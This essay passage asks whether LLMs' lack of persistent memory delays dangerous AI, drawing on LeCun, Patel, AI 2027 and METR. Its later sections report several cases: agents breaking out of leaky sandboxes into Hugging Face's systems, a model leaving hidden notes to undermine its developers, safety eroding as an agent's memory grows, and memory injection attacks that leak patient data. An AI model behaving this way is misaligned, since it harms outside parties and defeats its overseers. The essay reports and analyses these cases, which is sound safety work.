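*A Definition of AGI* (2025) deliberately does not count long context windows or retrieval as memory storage. It calls such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area hides a weakness in another, and argues that long windows will not scale to tasks needing weeks of accumulated context. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, agrees that models use windows and retrieval "to fake persistence". But he objects that the definition's equal weighting of ten abilities makes the gap look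 too small, since a system with no memory storage could still score 90%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recombines the scores so that strong abilities can't make up for a missing one.

### Is the base wrong, or just incomplete?

In the 2025 remarks quoted by The American Bazaar, LeCun dismissed retrieval and the associative memories that developers "bolt" onto an LLM as hacks. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that at the VivaTech conference in 2026 he again denied that LLMs offer a path to human-level intelligence.

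LeCun's own design attaches an associative memory to a world model, so his objection must be to what the memory is attached to, rather than to attaching one. A world model could use the jar's entry to predict what will happen if the robot opens the drawer, while an LLM with notes gets a sentence about the jar and has to reason in words. That may be a disadvantage for a robot, but it is much less clear that it matters for software or office work, where most of the relevant facts are already in text.

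*From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026), an opinion paper, argues against a sharp division between LLMs and world models. Dubois cites an experiment in which researchers trained a small language model only on moves in the board game Othello and could then read the full state of the board from its internal activity with more than 99% accuracy. So a network that predicts tokens can represent the state of a world, at least a simple one. But Dubois also lists persistence among the differences, because a general world model can store its state explicitly, while an LLM recomputes its state from the context at each pass. He proposes a gradual path from LLMs to LeCun's architecture, but none of its steps directly adds a stored state, so his argument is stronger on world models than on memory.

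In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, and Hiscott (2025) accept that LLMs have a real gap in memory storage, but not that they are the wrong starting point. They expect continual learning to require a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models, but probably not a new paradigm. They also quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, suggesting that a model could update its weights while working through its context. These are predictions by people who think the problem is tractable, and Titans and Hope are at most early evidence for these predictions.

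A more radical answer is to judge the model together with its files, rather than the model alone. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the general case in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes the address of a museum in a notebook and looks it up when he wants to go. They argued that the notebook plays the same role for Otto as memory does for other people, provided he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts its contents. By that standard, an LLM and its files could together have persistent memory. Sequoia Capital's *2026: This is AGI* takes a similarly practical view of agents, judging them by whether a customer could "hire" one. As a venture capital firm, Sequoia has an interest in judging them favorably.

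When the question is what AI can do, it makes sense to judge the whole system, because that is what users and employers deal with. The parts are also hard to score separately. When Chanhnourack gave the same retrieved evidence to different models and set-ups, the number of correct answers ranged from 93 to 479 out of 500. But judging the whole system also means counting its failures. An agent that repeats finished work because it didn't check its notes fails Clark and Chalmers's conditions. Todd argues similarly in *Do we already have AGI?* that if models only need better supporting software but nobody has built it, the capability doesn't exist yet.

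The notebook comparison works best for facts. Otto can look up an address, but he couldn't learn to ride a bicycle by reading his notes each morning. An LLM may need less practice than a person to follow written instructions, and good notes could be enough for many office tasks. But an LLM would probably need updated weights to learn skills that are hard to put into words.

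## What does the memory argument imply for when AI becomes dangerous?

If LLMs lack something that human-level AI needs, it is tempting to conclude that dangerous AI is a long way off. That conclusion requires four premises:

1. Human-level AI needs persistent memory.
2. LLMs will not acquire persistent memory without new ideas.
3. Those ideas will take a long time to find and put into practice.
4. AI cannot be seriously dangerous until it reaches human level.

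LeCun asserts the first two premises and a mild version of the third, and he comes close to asserting the fourth, though he does not set out the argument this way. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a Korean news report on LeCun's October visit to Seoul, quotes him as saying that AI taking over the world is science fiction and that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity.

LeCun's definition of human-level AI covers all human intellectual abilities, including remembering, so the first premise, that human-level AI needs memory, is easy to accept. But the same definition makes the fourth premise doubtful. A machine that couldn't remember last week would not count as human-level, yet it might still be better than any person at breaking into computers and could do a lot of damage.

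Whether LLMs need new ideas to gain persistent memory depends on the kind of memory. They can already keep track of changing facts using notes and retrieval, but learning new skills after release is still experimental. If LeCun is right that learning skills this way requires new ideas, the next question is how long those ideas will take to develop.

### How long does LeCun expect it to take?

LeCun told Fridman in March 2024 that human-level AI would take "at least a decade and probably much more". He said systems with large associative memories would come, but not tomorrow, because getting the known techniques to work together in a full system is hard. In October 2024 he wrote on X that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, and possibly much longer.

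These forecasts are less reassuring than his tone suggests. "Several years" from late 2024 could mean 2030. He has also never said how much of the delay he attributes to memory rather than to world models or planning, so we can't derive a date from the memory argument alone.

### Others who think memory is the bottleneck

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reached a similar diagnosis after trying to use LLMs as assistants. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) describes spending over a hundred hours on tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and co-write essays. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at these tasks, and they never improved with practice the way his human editors had. They picked up his style during a session and lost it when the session ended. Summaries didn't preserve enough either. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, would undo an optimization because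 its summary had left out the reason for it.

Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and handing the next student written instructions. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

Patel, though, thought the lack of memory would delay the danger and then make it arrive faster once the problem was solved, because copies of a model could pool what they learn on different jobs. If a thousand copies each worked for a day and combined their experience without loss, the model would gain almost three years of experience in a day. He thought such a system might quickly become superintelligent without any further advance in algorithms. Catastrophic forgetting would make such merging hard, however, and Patel expected to see flawed early versions first.

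He soon moderated that view. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) expected continual learning to arrive gradually and human-level learning to take another five to ten years. He also expected rival companies to copy each advance too quickly for any one of them to get far ahead.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, treats memory as one engineering step among several. In the story, the leading company has a model by January 2027 whose weights change every day as it trains on new data. In March, thousands of automated researchers help develop a form of memory in which the model passes long lists of numbers to itself instead of writing out its thoughts. Superintelligence follows by the end of the year. The scenario allows that LLMs have a memory problem, but assumes that automated researchers can solve it within months.

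For a while, the scenario's pace looked too fast. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted speed, which they later revised to about 75%. By April, faster progress in coding had led Kokotajlo to move one of his forecasts from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). That forecast was his median date for an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers. Forecasts changed more in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all predicted that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

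Patel moved in the same direction that month. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still says that models lack basic learning abilities, and that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but "can't be my video editor". He changed his forecast because AI might do the research that would fix this, not because he now thinks LLMs can remember.

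### Could AI find the missing ideas?

Much of the evidence for that prospect comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on an index that combines many benchmarks. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

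The figure is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The case for crediting AI is also hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

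A doubling of overall progress would mean a much larger boost to the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress depends on the computing power used for training and on better algorithms, which get more out of the same computing power. In terms of growth rates,

*g* = *g*(compute) + *g*(algorithms)

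Suppose each term used to be 1, so that *g* was 2. If *g* doubles to 4 while growth in computing power stays at 1, algorithms must be improving at a rate of 3, or three times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. She then assumes that algorithmic progress depends equally on researchers' labour *L* and on computing power for experiments *K*:

*g*(algorithms) ∝ √(*L* × *K*)

If *K* stays the same, *L* has to rise by a factor of four to nine, the square of the speed-up. She raises her estimate to about ten because the easiest improvements get used up first. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

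If this is roughly right, LLMs could need new ideas for memory and still get them soon. LeCun's own memory design supports that possibility, since it builds on work from 2016, and he told Fridman that many of the necessary techniques exist. Patel argues that AI is good at this sort of work, which takes persistence and wide knowledge of neighbouring fields. His example is the transformer, which he says researchers could have put together two years earlier.

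Two good reasons to doubt that the speed-up will carry over to memory are that useful memory is hard to specify and that quick tests of it are limited. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and it is hard to specify a memory that stays useful for a year. Patel suggests measuring how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen, which would test learning from experience, but over hours instead of months. Researchers can also replay recorded work quickly, as Wu and colleagues did with their 500 sessions, but recordings don't show how an agent's memory would have changed its later actions.

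The other doubt is whether AI will speed up the right kind of research. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind AI within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments far easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". If memory needs a different kind of model, as LeCun believes, faster engineering might help only a little.

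Researchers who take the acceleration seriously still disagree about where it leads. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 debate introduced by Patel (2026), Ege Erdil put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is compatible with LeCun's 2024 forecasts, but a 20% chance of AI surpassing every human expert within about two years is still worrying.

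### Does danger wait for human-level AI?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. For *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked LeCun about this and other incidents that year in which agents acted outside their intended limits. He called them "totally preventable" and blamed poor human oversight and system design. He said the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do", but their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He also said he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

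LeCun may well be right about the sandboxes, but his explanation doesn't support the argument that AI must reach human level to be dangerous. If the agents were only following instructions, then LLM-based systems with all the defects he lists can attack an outside company when their developers contain them badly. Better containment or oversight would reduce the danger, but neither has anything to do with memory.

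One could reply that a break-in is a different sort of harm from extinction. LeCun often uses animals to make this sort of point. In May 2024 he wrote on X that before anyone urgently works out how to control systems much smarter than people, they need a hint of a design for one smarter than a house cat. But AI agents can write software, which a cat can't. Robots do lag behind, and even Erdil expects them to do only simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed by 2027, but an agent doesn't need a body to break into a computer.

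LeCun accepts that current AI is good at software development, which makes up a large part of AI research. In Seoul he argued that progress happens gradually in many fields, so no superhuman AI will suddenly appear. METR's findings don't show a sudden leap either, but steady progress can become very fast if each generation of models speeds up work on the next.

METR assesses the risk from automated R&D without asking whether a model has all human abilities. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 2026 models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research.

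Some researchers are far more worried. According to Patel's summary, quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety researcher Christiano sees a one-in-three chance, without a slowdown, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Such a takeover would presumably require plans that last for weeks or months, so memory would matter, though a folder of notes might be enough.

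### LeCun's other reason for calm

LeCun's optimism does not rest only on how far away human-level AI is. He thinks people can build it to be controllable. In his slides from 2023 and 2024, the costs that the system minimizes when it plans include "guardrails" that it can't change. In simplified form, it picks the actions *a* that minimize

*T*(*ŝ*(*a*)) + *G*(*ŝ*(*a*))

where *ŝ*(*a*) is the series of states that the world model predicts, *T* measures how far they are from completing the task, and *G* penalizes unsafe ones. An LLM can ignore a written instruction, but this system would check every plan against its guardrails before acting.

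The design's advantage depends on getting *G* right. If breaking a rule adds a penalty of 10 but lowers the task penalty by 12, the system will break the rule, so the most important guardrails would have to be absolute limits. Someone also has to express "unsafe" in a form the system can compute.

Memory adds another weak point because the guardrails apply to the states the system predicts, and those predictions start from the contents of its memory. Suppose a household robot has a guardrail against serving peanuts to anyone with a peanut allergy. If its memory wrongly lists a jar of peanut butter as almond butter, a plan to make an allergic person a sandwich from that jar passes the check.

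### What lasting memory adds to the risk

An agent that starts every session afresh is safer in some ways, because it can't continue a plan it made yesterday or build on yesterday's mistake. This protection is limited, since a harmful tendency in the weights is present in every session and every copy, although the agent would still have to start its plan again each time.

An agent with persistent memory can pass its aims on to future instances of itself. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes tests of an early version of the model by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. In some of them, the model left hidden notes for future instances to try to undermine its developers' intentions. The attempts would probably have failed in practice, but they show that a model can try to use notes as memory for its own purposes.

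Memory can also change an agent's behaviour after its developers have tested it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent accumulate a record of its own past work while its weights stayed fixed. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. A developer who tested the agent only with an empty memory would have released it without seeing this drop.

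Attackers can plant false memories too. In *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed that an ordinary user could do this by sending an agent carefully worded requests, without access to its memory store. In one set-up, when another user asked about a particular patient, the planted records led the agent to look up a different patient's data. The attackers got their records into memory in more than 95% of attempts. In a system without lasting memory, the effect of the same trick would normally end with the conversation.

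How serious these risks are depends partly on the form of the memory. A developer can read a file of notes and delete a false line. A false belief is much harder to find in a network's weights, or in the lists of numbers that both LeCun's design and the *AI 2027* scenario use for memory.
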